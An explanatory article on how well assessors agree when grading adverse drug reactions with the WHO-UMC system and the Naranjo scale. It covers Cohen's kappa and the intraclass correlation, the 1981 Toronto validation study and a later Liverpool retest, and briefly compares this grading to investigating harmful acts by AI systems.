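# Agreement between assessors using the WHO-UMC and Naranjo drug reaction scales, and its bearing on AI incidents

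## The two scales and how agreement is measured

An adverse drug reaction is a harmful, unintended effect of a drug given at normal doses. When a patient falls ill while taking a drug, a doctor, regulator or researcher may have to judge how likely it is that the drug caused the patient's illness. This judgement is called causality assessment, and the person who makes it is the assessor. Assessors usually place the case on a graded scale that runs from something like "certain" to "unlikely".

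*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2008 systematic review that counted 34 such methods, and specialists still do not agree on which is best. The two best known are the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale. The WHO-UMC system consists of written definitions of six categories. The assessor weighs all the evidence at once and picks the definition that fits, a procedure known as global introspection. The Naranjo scale consists of ten questions with points attached to the answers, and the total determines the category.

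A grade is of little use if it depends on who read the file. Researchers therefore measure inter-rater reliability by giving the same cases to several assessors and checking how often their grades match. This doesn't establish validity, which is whether the grades are correct, because two assessors can agree and both be wrong. People who investigate harmful acts by AI systems make a similar judgment about single events when they ask whether an act came from misaligned goals (aims the system pursues that its developers or users did not intend) or from something else. The drug scales, which assessors have used for more than forty years, are a precedent for trying to answer that question with a graded checklist.

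### Why one patient's illness is hard to blame on a drug

In an invented case, a patient comes to hospital with a fever and starts on an antibiotic. Two days later a rash covers her chest. The doctor stops the antibiotic and the rash fades within the week. The drug is a plausible cause, because textbooks list rash among its side effects. But some viruses cause the same rash, her fever could well be viral, and viral rashes fade too.

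Her case is typical. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, pointed out that drug reactions have nonspecific signs, that other possible causes are usually present, and that the event often looks just like the disease being treated. Laboratory tests seldom help, because most reactions have no test that could identify the drug as the cause.

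The remaining evidence is the patient's own history with the drug. Dechallenge means stopping the drug to see whether the event subsides. It is easy and doctors do it anyway, but it is weak evidence in any illness that gets better by itself. Rechallenge means giving the drug again to see whether the event returns. This is the closest thing to an experiment on a single patient, but doctors can rarely justify it because it deliberately risks a second injury. As a result, few cases fall at either end of a scale. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* (2018) puts most of them in between, at "possible" or "probable".

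Clinicians judge, often informally, whether a drug caused a reaction so they can decide whether the patient should stay on it. Regulators grade the reports that doctors and patients send in, and use the grades to spot new risks and to weigh a medicine's benefits against its harms. Drug companies and clinical trial investigators make the same judgements, according to *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011), which introduced the Liverpool tool, a later flowchart of yes/no questions. The journal *Annals of Pharmacotherapy* also requires authors to complete a Naranjo assessment before it publishes their case reports.

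The importance of a single grade depends on how it is used. A clinician must act on one case, while a drug-monitoring centre typically needs several reports before it identifies a safety signal, meaning evidence of a possible new risk. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* describes how its staff judge such a series of reports by the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list that includes the strength of an association, its consistency and whether a larger dose brings a larger effect. Errors in single grades can cancel out across a series, at least if they are not all in the same direction. They matter more in surveys that count reactions, which usually include only events graded "definite" or "probable", so a case wrongly moved from "probable" to "possible" is left out of the total.

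Some bodies have a committee assess causation. Collet, MacDonald and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring signals for vaccine safety*, called the attribution of cause in an individual report "fraught with challenges" and described a standard form that leads the members of an expert panel through the evidence point by point. Like the Naranjo scale, the form is meant to bring assessors closer to agreement by having them consider the same points in the same order.

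### The WHO-UMC system

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, in Sweden, developed its system together with the national centres that take part in the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme. It intended a practical tool for single case reports. The criteria for the six categories, in condensed form, are these:

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After stopping the drug | Further conditions |
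|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Neither disease nor other drugs can explain the event | Plausible response, pharmacologically or pathologically | The event is a specific disorder or a recognised drug effect; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
| Probable / likely | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs are unlikely causes | Clinically reasonable response | No rechallenge needed |
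| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear | None |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable, though not impossible | Disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations | No criterion | None |
| Conditional / unclassified | No criterion | No criterion | No criterion | A proper assessment needs more data, or someone is still examining them |
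| Unassessable / unclassifiable | No criterion | No criterion | No criterion | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it |

The first four categories are ranked by the strength of the evidence that the drug caused the reaction. "Conditional" and "unassessable" fall outside this ranking because they describe how complete or usable the case record is.

The Centre suggests that the assessor start with "possible" or "probable", whichever feels right, because these are by far the most frequent grades. The assessor then checks the category's criteria against the report. If the report seems stronger than the category requires, the assessor tries the next category up, and if it seems weaker, the next one down.

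Small differences in wording affect which category a case falls into. For "certain" the timing must be plausible, which the Centre says requires a positive, detailed argument that the drug was responsible. For "probable" the timing need only be reasonable, meaning not unreasonable. The same contrast applies to what happened after the patient stopped the drug. Only "certain" also requires the event to be a specific medical disorder or a recognised pharmacological phenomenon. The Centre's examples are grey baby syndrome, which the antibiotic chloramphenicol can cause in newborns, and a severe allergic reaction immediately after a drug that the patient had received before. A less specific event, such as our patient's rash, cannot be "certain" even if it returns on rechallenge.

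The choice between "probable" and "possible" depends mainly on whether another explanation is as likely as the drug. Missing or unclear information about what happened after the drug was stopped also points to "possible". In the rash case, the timing is reasonable and the rash faded when the patient stopped the antibiotic, so the grade depends on how likely the assessor thinks a virus is. An assessor who thinks a virus is unlikely will choose "probable", and one who thinks it is as likely as the drug will choose "possible".

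The guidance is unclear about how to classify the rash if an assessor thinks the virus is the better explanation. The table of criteria lists both improbable timing and plausible alternatives under "unlikely", with a note that assessors should reasonably comply with all the points. The accompanying text, however, joins the two conditions with "and/or". The rash therefore stays at "possible" if both conditions are required, because its timing fits the drug, but can drop to "unlikely" if either is enough. The Centre acknowledges more generally that the semantics of the definitions are critical and that individual judgements may therefore differ.

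According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, standardised assessment can reduce disagreement between assessors and sort reports by how likely it is that the drug caused the event, but it cannot measure that likelihood accurately, prove causation, or turn uncertainty into certainty.

### The Naranjo scale

Claudio Naranjo and colleagues, based mainly at Toronto's Addiction Research Foundation and the University of Toronto, published the second method in 1981. The wording below is shortened from a worksheet, *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, which accompanies the scale's entry in LiverTox, a reference work on drugs and the liver from the US National Institutes of Health.

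| Question | Yes | No | Do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient received the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist (a substance that counteracts it)? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
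| 5. Are there alternative causes that could have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 6. Did it reappear when the patient received a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in blood or other fluids at toxic concentrations? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
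| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The Naranjo total ranges from −4 to 13. A score of 0 or less means "doubtful", 1 to 4 "possible", 5 to 8 "probable", and 9 or more "definite". The score is not a percentage, so a total of 7 does not mean a 70% chance that the drug caused the reaction. Gallagher and colleagues object that neither the original paper nor any later one justified the weights or the cut-offs.

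On the Naranjo scale, an event that begins after the first dose scores two points. A clear alternative cause subtracts only one, which leaves the case at 1, "possible". To reach "doubtful", the case must lose another point, which happens only if the event did not return when the drug was given again, or did return when the patient was given a placebo. Most patients never undergo either test, so ordinary cases can rarely be graded "doubtful", however good the alternative explanation.

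The top category is hard to reach as well. Without a rechallenge, a placebo test or a blood level, the highest possible total is exactly 9, and a case reaches it only if all seven remaining answers point to the drug as the cause. One of those answers requires a similar reaction in the past, which many patients will not have had. According to LiverTox, an assessor may answer "yes" to the rechallenge question if the causal link is well known and a rechallenge is out of the question for clinical or ethical reasons. This adds two points, but the assessor has to judge whether it applies.

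On the Naranjo scale, "Do not know" scores 0 and covers both missing information and questions that do not apply to the case. Assessors should use it sparingly, according to LiverTox.

### Scoring the rash

The invented patient scores 5 points on nine of the ten Naranjo questions. Textbooks list the reaction (+1). The rash appeared after the first dose (+2) and improved when she stopped the drug (+1). A nurse described it in the notes, which LiverTox counts as objective evidence (+1). Nobody gave her the antibiotic again, tried a placebo, measured a blood level or changed the dose, so those four questions score 0. She had never taken the drug or one like it before, which also scores 0. The remaining question is about alternative causes. The last column of the table shows the result if the rash had also returned on rechallenge, which would add 2 points.

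| Are there alternative causes? | Points | Total | Category | With a positive rechallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: she had a virus that produces such rashes | −1 | 4 | Possible | 6, probable |
| Do not know: nobody tested for one | 0 | 5 | Probable | 7, probable |
| No: a full investigation excluded other causes | +2 | 7 | Probable | 9, definite |

The first two rows differ by one point but fall into different categories, while the second and third differ by two points and share a category. How often assessors disagree on the category therefore depends partly on how close their cases' scores are to a cut-off. Naranjo and colleagues recognized this problem and recommended that assessors use the scores themselves, since no one had shown that four distinct categories exist in nature.

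The middle row is also odd. If the hospital never looks for a virus, the case is graded higher than if it looks and finds one. This scoring is defensible, because missing evidence should count neither for nor against the drug. But the scale also defines a "probable" reaction in words, as one that the patient's clinical state could not reasonably explain, and nobody has established that for the case with 5 points.

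The WHO-UMC system has no neutral answer of this kind. An assessor who does not know about the virus must still judge it either an unlikely explanation or an equally good one, or mark the case as conditional and wait for more data.

The Toronto assessors disagreed most on the question about alternative causes. Its three answers differ by how thoroughly someone investigated, which an assessor reading a thin file has to guess. LiverTox reserves "no" for a systematic and complete evaluation. If the file doesn't mention a virus, one assessor may assume the doctors considered and dismissed it while another assumes nobody thought of it, which would put their scores two points apart.

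### Agreement beyond chance

Counting the cases on which two assessors give the same grade is a misleading way to measure agreement. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* (2015) shows why with made-up figures. Observer A answers "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects and "no" for the other 80, while observer C answers "no" every time. They agree on 80% of the subjects, although C could have given the same answers without assessing anyone.

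Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of cases on which the two assessors would match if each gave "yes" and "no" in their usual proportions but without regard to the case. The numerator is how much their actual agreement exceeded chance agreement, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded it. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means they agreed less often than expected by chance. Observers A and C have a kappa of exactly 0.

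Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the assessors, which matters for every study of the drug scales. Suppose two assessors sort 100 cases into "the drug caused it" and "something else caused it", and agree on 90. Those 90 cases can be split between the two categories in different ways, and kappa varies with the split.

| | Even mix | Lopsided mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both blame the drug | 45 | 85 |
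| Only the first assessor blames it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second assessor blames it | 5 | 5 |
| Both blame something else | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

With the even mix, each assessor blames the drug in half the cases. By chance, both would blame it in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both would clear it in another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. With the lopsided mix, each assessor blames the drug in 90% of cases. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, even though the assessors agree in 90% of cases with either mix.

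Statisticians call this the "kappa paradox" or the "base rate problem" (University at Buffalo, *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*). Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give an example from veterinary records in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners passed or failed the left eyes of 60 dogs before breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but 52 of those were joint passes and only one was a joint fail, and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the 53 agreements into 27 joint passes and 26 joint fails, leaving the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

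The low figure is more than an artefact. In the lopsided table above, at least one assessor cleared the drug in 15 cases, but both cleared it in only 5. These two assessors do not reliably pick out the events that the drug did not cause, and this is not apparent from the 90% agreement. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement for each category separately. Agreement for a category is twice the number of joint verdicts in it, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the total number of disagreements. In the lopsided table this gives 170/180, or 0.94, for blaming the drug and 10/20, or 0.50, for clearing it. In the even table both figures are 0.90.

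Still, the case mix can pull kappa down when the assessors' skill has not changed at all. Bland gives a formula for a simple model in which each assessor is right with probability q, whatever the truth about the case, and a proportion p of the cases truly belongs to the first category:

kappa = p(1 − p) / [ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p) ]

If assessors are right 95% of the time, kappa is 0.81 when half the cases are true reactions, 0.61 when one in ten is, and 0.25 when one in fifty is. As far as anyone knows, drug assessors are not this accurate, and they have more than two categories to choose from, but their kappa also depends on the mix of cases. A kappa from one collection of cases is therefore not directly comparable with a kappa from another. The same assessors will get a higher kappa on cases picked so that the rare categories are well represented than on the ordinary run of reports.

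Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the even table runs from 0.68 to 0.92. For the lopsided table, which also has 100 cases, it runs from 0.12 to 0.77, a range that fits nearly any judgment of how well the assessors agree. Several of the drug studies used fewer than 100 cases.

With more than two assessors, researchers calculate either a kappa for each pair or a single figure for the whole group, which some papers call a global kappa. Seven assessors make 21 pairs, and agreement can vary widely from pair to pair. A range of pairwise kappas shows that variation, which a global kappa does not.

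### Near misses, scores and wide splits

Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. That seems harsh on a four-step scale, where "probable" is closer to "possible" than to "doubtful". Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty. Linear weights give disagreements of one, two and three steps penalties of 1, 2 and 3, while quadratic weights give them penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

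The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. In an example from the University of York's course notes *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a family doctor and a health visitor each rate the physical health of 366 people as poor, fair, good or excellent. Plain kappa for their ratings is 0.13, compared with 0.23 using linear weights and 0.35 using quadratic weights. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to fix the weights in advance, but according to the notes, people probably use their software's default in practice. Gallagher and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues both used linear weights for their pairs of assessors, so their figures are comparable in this respect.

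The intraclass correlation is for numbers, such as Naranjo totals or categories coded from 1 to 4. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the cases:

intraclass correlation = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between assessors + leftover error)

If the cases contribute a variance of 8, and the assessors and the leftover error contribute 1 each, the intraclass correlation is 8/10, or 0.80. If the same assessors rate cases that are more alike, so that the cases contribute only 2, it drops to 2/4, or 0.50. Kappa also depends on the case mix, as expected of a statistic that Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, describe as directly analogous to the intraclass correlation.

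This measure has more than one version, and they differ in whether an assessor's consistent leniency lowers the result. Suppose one assessor always scores two points above another. An ordinary correlation coefficient between their scores is a perfect 1, and so is the "consistency" form of the intraclass correlation, because the two rank the cases identically. The "absolute agreement" form is lower because it counts 4 and 6, for example, as different scores, and these fall in different categories on the Naranjo scale. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating both forms, because a gap between them indicates a systematic bias of this kind. Absolute agreement is the form that matters to anyone who acts on the category, and Mouton and colleagues used it.

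Extreme disagreement, a much simpler measure, is the percentage of cases that two assessors placed in categories that are not adjacent, such as "possible" and "definite". Clinicians would probably care about this figure most. Mouton and colleagues used a slightly wider definition than Gallagher and colleagues, also counting cases that one assessor called unassessable and the other graded. But if a scale leads assessors to place nearly every case in one of two adjacent categories, extreme disagreement will be rare even if they choose between the two at random.

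### What counts as good agreement

Researchers usually translate kappa into a word. The two common sets of labels are Landis and Koch's and a slight adaptation of theirs by the statistician Douglas Altman.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch (1977) | Altman (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | No label |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
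| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |

These divisions are conventions and were not derived from the consequences of a wrong grade. Landis and Koch called them "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for one worked example. In that example, which closely resembles drug assessment, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, graded patients' records as certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients, and the Winnipeg neurologist was readier to use the upper grades. Kappa for those patients is 0.208, so whether their agreement counts as "slight" or "fair" depends on rounding.

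Bland prefers Altman's labels, partly because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true to him. He adds that neither set helps much in judging what a result means clinically, because how much agreement is good enough depends on what people will do with the grade. Drug researchers have not settled on one set. Gallagher and colleagues in Liverpool used Altman's labels, and Mouton and colleagues in Cape Town used Landis and Koch's, so a kappa of 0.65 would be "good" in the first paper and "substantial" in the second.

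## The 1981 Toronto test of the Naranjo scale

The paper that introduced the Naranjo scale also reported its first test. Earlier studies had found that specialists often disagreed about whether a drug had caused a reaction, and that giving them all the same questions did not necessarily help. In *Judgments of trained observers on adverse drug reactions* (Blanc, Leuenberger and colleagues, 1979), three observers answered a set of questions about 68 cases, and their answers placed each case at one of five degrees of probability. The agreement ratio for any two observers was only 0.6 to 0.7. At least two observers graded 54 reactions as certain or probable, but all three blamed the same drug in only 27 of those.

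Naranjo and colleagues wanted a method simple enough for routine use. They suspected that clinicians rarely used the existing scoring systems because these were too detailed and took too long.

### Three rounds with the same 63 cases

The Toronto group drew 63 test cases at random from 335 cases of adverse drug reactions published in 1978 in five leading medical journals, with the *British Medical Journal* and the *Lancet* supplying 39 of them. Two physicians and four pharmacists independently graded every case in three rounds. The order of the cases changed each time to make it harder to learn from one round to the next.

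In the first round, the assessors worked only from written definitions of the four categories. A "definite" reaction had to follow the drug at a reasonable interval (or come with a toxic drug level), match a known response to the drug, improve when the patient stopped taking it, and return on re-exposure. A "probable" reaction did not have to return on re-exposure, but it had to be one that the patient's condition could not reasonably explain. A "possible" reaction could be due to the patient's disease, and a "doubtful" reaction was likely due to something other than a drug.

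Six weeks later the same six people scored the same cases with the Naranjo scale, and they rescored them with it about four months after that.

| Round | Method | Agreement, by pair | Kappa, by pair | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Category definitions | 41–57% | 0.21–0.37 | 0.49 |
| Second | Naranjo scale | 83–92% | 0.69–0.86 | 0.92 |
| Third | Naranjo scale | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 |

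These first-round ranges come from the paper's results table. The abstract gives slightly wider ranges, 38% to 63% for agreement and 0.21 to 0.40 for kappa, with no explanation of the difference. The improvement is large by either set of figures, and agreement rose in all 15 pairs of assessors. The smallest gain in kappa was from 0.37 to 0.70, and the largest was from 0.27 to 0.86.

The rise in the intraclass correlation is harder to interpret. The first round produced no scores, so Naranjo and colleagues coded the four categories from 1 to 4. In the later rounds they used the raw total scores, which can differ even within a category. Kappa is based on the categories throughout, so it is the fairer measure of the gain.

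The assessors also spread their grades over fewer categories when they used the scale. Chance agreement, calculated from raw agreement and kappa, was between about 0.19 and 0.33 in the first round, close to the 0.25 expected if both assessors use four categories equally often. In the second round it was between about 0.39 and 0.45. Some of the rise in raw agreement is therefore due to chance, since grades match by chance more often when they fall into fewer categories. Kappa corrects for this, and it still roughly doubled or more for nearly every pair.

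The third round was meant to check that the second round's results were not a fluke. The correlation between pairs of assessors stayed high, at 0.84 to 0.94. The paper gives no kappa between assessors for this round, but each assessor's grades matched their own from four months earlier in 80% to 97% of cases.

A separate test used patients at Toronto Western Hospital instead of journal articles. Three attending physicians who had not taken part in the main test scored 28 suspected reactions that the researchers had collected prospectively. Their agreement was good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80, but they did not also grade the cases by the definitions, so the test doesn't show how well they would have agreed without the scale.

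### Did the scale cause the gain?

Every assessor used the definitions first and the scale second. By the second round they had already read and graded all 63 cases, which could have brought their grades closer together whatever method they used. The study had no comparison group that used the definitions in both rounds, so it could not measure this effect.

Naranjo and colleagues thought their data ruled out the possibility that agreement might have been as high without the scale. They pointed out that agreement between assessors was poor in the first round, and that each assessor's first-round grades also matched that person's own later grades poorly. The match between the first and second rounds was only 36% to 67%.

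This reply is weaker than it looks, because the assessors used the definitions in the first round and the scale in the second. Comparing a person's grades from those rounds cannot show how consistent that person would have been using the definitions both times. The third round cannot show this either, because it came after more practice and again used the scale. The low match between the first two rounds does show that each assessor moved between a third and nearly two thirds of the cases to a new category, so when the assessors came to agree, it was often on a grade they had not given before.

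Two other studies with the same before-and-after design suggest that a second reading by itself does little to improve agreement. In *A study of adverse reaction algorithms in a drug surveillance program*, Louik, Lacouture and colleagues (1985) had four assessors grade 50 case reports from a children's drug-monitoring programme, first by general guidelines and several months later by the strict criteria of a published algorithm. Agreement was poor both times.

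In *An algorithm for the operational assessment of adverse drug reactions* (1979), Leventhal, Hutchinson and colleagues asked four experienced physicians and four interns to judge 30 cases. Two months later, all eight judged the cases again using a scoring system that Michael Kramer and colleagues had just developed. The experienced physicians became significantly more consistent, but the interns' improvement was not significant, although they were also seeing the cases for the second time. With only four interns, a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected.

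The Toronto gain was far larger than practice is likely to produce, so the scale probably caused most of it. The scale may have done better partly because the definitions were hard to apply. Suppose a patient dies from a recognised side effect and no disease can explain the death. The event did not improve when the drug was stopped, so it fails the definition of "probable", but it also fails the definition of "possible", because the patient's disease could not have caused it. Each assessor has to stretch one of the definitions, and they may choose different ones. The scale avoids this problem because any set of answers gives a total and every total belongs to a category. The death would probably score 6, which is "probable": one point for earlier reports, two for timing, two for the absence of other causes and one for objective evidence. The gain might have been smaller if the scale had been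 compared with another set of definitions, such as the WHO-UMC categories.

The study by Louik and colleagues also gives reason not to expect the same gain everywhere. Their cases came from routine monitoring, whereas the Toronto cases had been written up for journals. A doctor who writes a case report usually chooses a persuasive case, gives the dates, and explains why other causes are unlikely. An assessor can answer many of the ten questions from such a report, but not from a thin hospital file.

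Journals also publish some cases with a fairly obvious cause. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, reviewed reactions first reported in 1963 in four journals. The same journals later supplied 51 of the 63 Toronto cases. Of the 47 reports that were essentially anecdotal, 14 described kinds of reaction unlikely to be false alarms. If the 1978 reports were similar, a fair number of the Toronto cases were easy to judge, though most were not.

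Naranjo and colleagues asked whether agreement was artificially high because the cases came from published reports and fell into only three categories, with none in "doubtful". They thought this unlikely, because the scores covered a broad range, up to 12 out of a possible 13, and because the hospital physicians also agreed well. The broad range of scores addresses the concern about having only three categories, but not the concern that published cases are unusually complete. Completeness alone can't explain the improvement, since the assessors read the same reports in the first round and agreed poorly. It could still explain why the scale did so well on these cases, because scored questions only help if the report contains the answers.

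The assessors may not have been typical users, either. The paper does not name them, but its nine authors include three physicians whom it calls experts, and the other six appear to be two physicians and four pharmacists, the same mix as the panel. If these six were the assessors, they had helped to develop the scale and would have known the intended meaning of each question. Assessors elsewhere have not always agreed as closely. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, a 2017 hospital study, reported a kappa of only 0.20 for the scale.

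### The question about alternative causes

A scored questionnaire lets researchers see where assessors disagree. In Toronto, they disagreed most often on question 5, about alternative causes, where the pharmacists were generally more willing than the physicians to answer "do not know".

Naranjo and colleagues attributed this to complex cases and differences in training, and said they should have expected it. They noted that Hutchinson and colleagues, who worked on the Kramer system, had the same difficulty even though their assessors had very detailed instructions. Longer instructions are therefore unlikely to solve the problem completely. The Toronto group conceded that in some complicated cases "no algorithm can substitute for clinical experience".

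This difference in professional habit can change the result, because a physician's "no" to question 5 scores two points more than a pharmacist's "do not know". "Yes" and "no" are three points apart, which equals the largest gap between any two assessors in the study. That gap occurred in a single case, which the paper describes as very complicated. The paper doesn't identify the question behind the gap, but question 5 alone could have produced it.

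Most of the other questions concern what happened or what somebody recorded, such as whether the event followed the drug, whether it came back, or whether a laboratory measured a toxic level. The scale improves agreement by making these parts of the problem matters of record. Question 5 still requires the assessor to judge what else could have made the patient ill, which is much of what they had to decide without the scale.

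### Scores or categories

Naranjo and colleagues preferred raw scores to the four categories, which date from 1966, because they thought the boundaries between categories caused some of the remaining disagreement.

They found support for this in their own second round, where the correlations between the assessors' raw scores were all above 0.90, while the kappas for the categories were mostly between 0.70 and 0.80.

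These two statistics are not directly comparable, because an ordinary correlation is unaffected when one assessor is consistently more lenient than another. The Toronto intraclass correlation does reflect such differences, and it was also high, at 0.92. Leniency therefore can't explain much of the gap, so the argument about boundaries still holds.

A high correlation can still leave many small differences, though. Yarnold (2015), in *UniODA vs. Spearman Rank ρ*, reanalysed the Naranjo scores that two experts had given to 129 difficult cases in a 1995 study. The rank correlation was strong, at 0.79, but Yarnold's best rule for predicting one expert's score from the other's was exactly right in only 45 cases (35%) and off by one point in another 61. The journal belongs to the company that sells this method of analysis, but the counts are easy to check from the table in the article. They fit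 the Toronto group's view that disagreements are usually small, and suggest that a single point on the scale means very little.

Reporting the score only postpones the difficulty, because doctors and surveys still need a cut-off to act on it.

It is also unclear what a score measures. Five years later Naranjo and Kramer themselves helped to propose a different approach, in a report by Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues (1986), *A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment*. According to its abstract, the new approach met basic criteria for assessing causation, and no other available technique did. It starts with the odds that the drug was responsible, given what is known about such patients before the event, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence:

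odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the drug was the cause / probability of the evidence if something else was)

In the invented case, suppose that 90% of rashes from the antibiotic fade within a week of stopping it, and that 90% of viral rashes fade in the same time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the fading should not change the odds that the antibiotic caused the rash. If only 30% of viral rashes faded that quickly, the ratio would be 3 and the odds would triple. The Naranjo scale adds one point either way. Two assessors will easily agree on that point, even though it may not be evidence that the antibiotic caused the rash.

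The Bayesian method gives each piece of evidence a weight that fits the case, but the assessor has to estimate many probabilities for which there may be little data. Lane and colleagues accepted that the method needed much more work before it would be easy to apply.

### Comparison with the Kramer algorithm

The 1981 paper also compared the Naranjo scale with the longer Kramer algorithm. Scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.82 across the 63 cases, lower than the correlation between any two Toronto assessors using the Naranjo scale in the second round. Changing the method apparently altered the ranking of the cases more than changing the assessor did.

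Busto, Naranjo and Sellers (1982), in *Comparison of two recently published algorithms*, then compared the reliability of the Naranjo scale and the Kramer algorithm. Two assessors scored 63 randomly selected reactions, apparently the same set, with both methods, a year apart. The intraclass correlation was 0.96 for Naranjo and 0.86 for Kramer.

Both figures are very high, and the difference between them comes from one pair of assessors. All three authors had helped to develop the Naranjo scale. The result is good evidence that the shorter method did not make these two assessors less consistent, but weak evidence that other assessors would be more consistent with it. A short questionnaire also gives people fewer opportunities to differ, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean that the questionnaire is better at distinguishing drug reactions from other events.

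An independent test of the Kramer algorithm on routine cases gave a less clear result. In *Consistency of assessment of adverse drug reactions in psychiatric hospitals* (1986), two experienced assessors graded 80 reactions by their own judgement and, four weeks later, with the algorithm. Raw agreement fell from 81% to 69%, but weighted kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.62. The paper favoured unaided judgement because its raw agreement was higher, but noted that the grades given this way were "nonspecific". If the assessors habitually gave many cases the same grade, much of the 81% agreement would have been due to chance, and the kappas would suggest that the algorithm was the better method.

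Agreement was lower when patients took several drugs, especially with the algorithm. For these patients, the Toronto group advised scoring each drug separately and treating the one with the highest total as the most likely cause. Two assessors can then disagree about several totals instead of one.

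## Seven assessors retest the Naranjo scale in Liverpool

The Toronto group had tested the Naranjo scale mainly on published cases, and probably with assessors who had helped to develop it. Thirty years later, Gallagher and colleagues in Liverpool used it under more ordinary conditions. They were studying drug reactions in children and planned to grade them with the scale. Seven investigators independently scored the first 40 consecutive cases in which a suspected reaction had brought a child to hospital. The team included nurses, pharmacists and physicians, whose experience of formal causality assessment ranged from minimal to advanced. They worked from raw clinical data rather than from reports written to persuade.

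Their global kappa was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.54. When they scored 40 new cases from the same study, it was 0.44 (0.33 to 0.55). Both figures are "moderate" on Altman's scale.

### Agreement below the Toronto level

| | Toronto, second round | Liverpool, original cases | Liverpool, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Cases | 63, published | 40, hospital | 40, hospital |
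| Raw agreement, by pair | 83–92% | About 63–93% | 63–90% |
| Kappa, by pair | 0.69–0.86 | 0.27–0.86 | 0.19–0.81 |
| Global kappa | Not reported | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The lowest raw agreement that Gallagher and colleagues report for the original cases, 43%, looks like a copying error. Their results table lists the same six percentages for one assessor's pairs under both the Naranjo scale and the Liverpool tool. One of those pairs is listed with 43% agreement and a kappa of 0.47. Both figures can't be right, because the pair's mix of grades would produce more than 43% agreement by chance, which would make kappa negative. The kappas and grade counts imply a true minimum of about 63%.

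In each set, the best Liverpool pair agreed as closely as the Toronto assessors, but none of the other 20 pairs reached a kappa of 0.69, the lowest figure in Toronto.

A small part of the gap comes from the mix of grades. Nearly all the Liverpool grades were "possible" or "probable", so two assessors would have matched by chance on about half the cases, compared with 39% to 45% in Toronto. The Toronto pairs agreed on 86% of cases on average, and their kappa would still have been about 0.71 with Liverpool's chance agreement of 0.51. Most of the gap arises because the Liverpool assessors agreed less often, on a little over 70% of cases.

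The mix of grades matters more when comparing one Liverpool pair with another. Among the new cases, two pairs each agreed on 80%, but one had a kappa of 0.61 and the other 0.41. In the pair with the lower kappa, one assessor rated 36 of the 40 cases "probable" and the other rated 28 "probable". If they had assigned grades at random in the proportions they used, they would have agreed on 66% of cases. The pair with the higher kappa divided the cases more evenly between "possible" and "probable", so their chance agreement was about 50%.

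The study doesn't show why agreement was lower than in Toronto. The assessors had not written the questions, and the files were less tidy than journal articles. Their patients were sick children, many of whom had cancer, while most of the Toronto cases came from general medical journals. Any of these differences could have mattered. The result was similar on the second set of 40 cases, so an unlucky first sample is an unlikely explanation.

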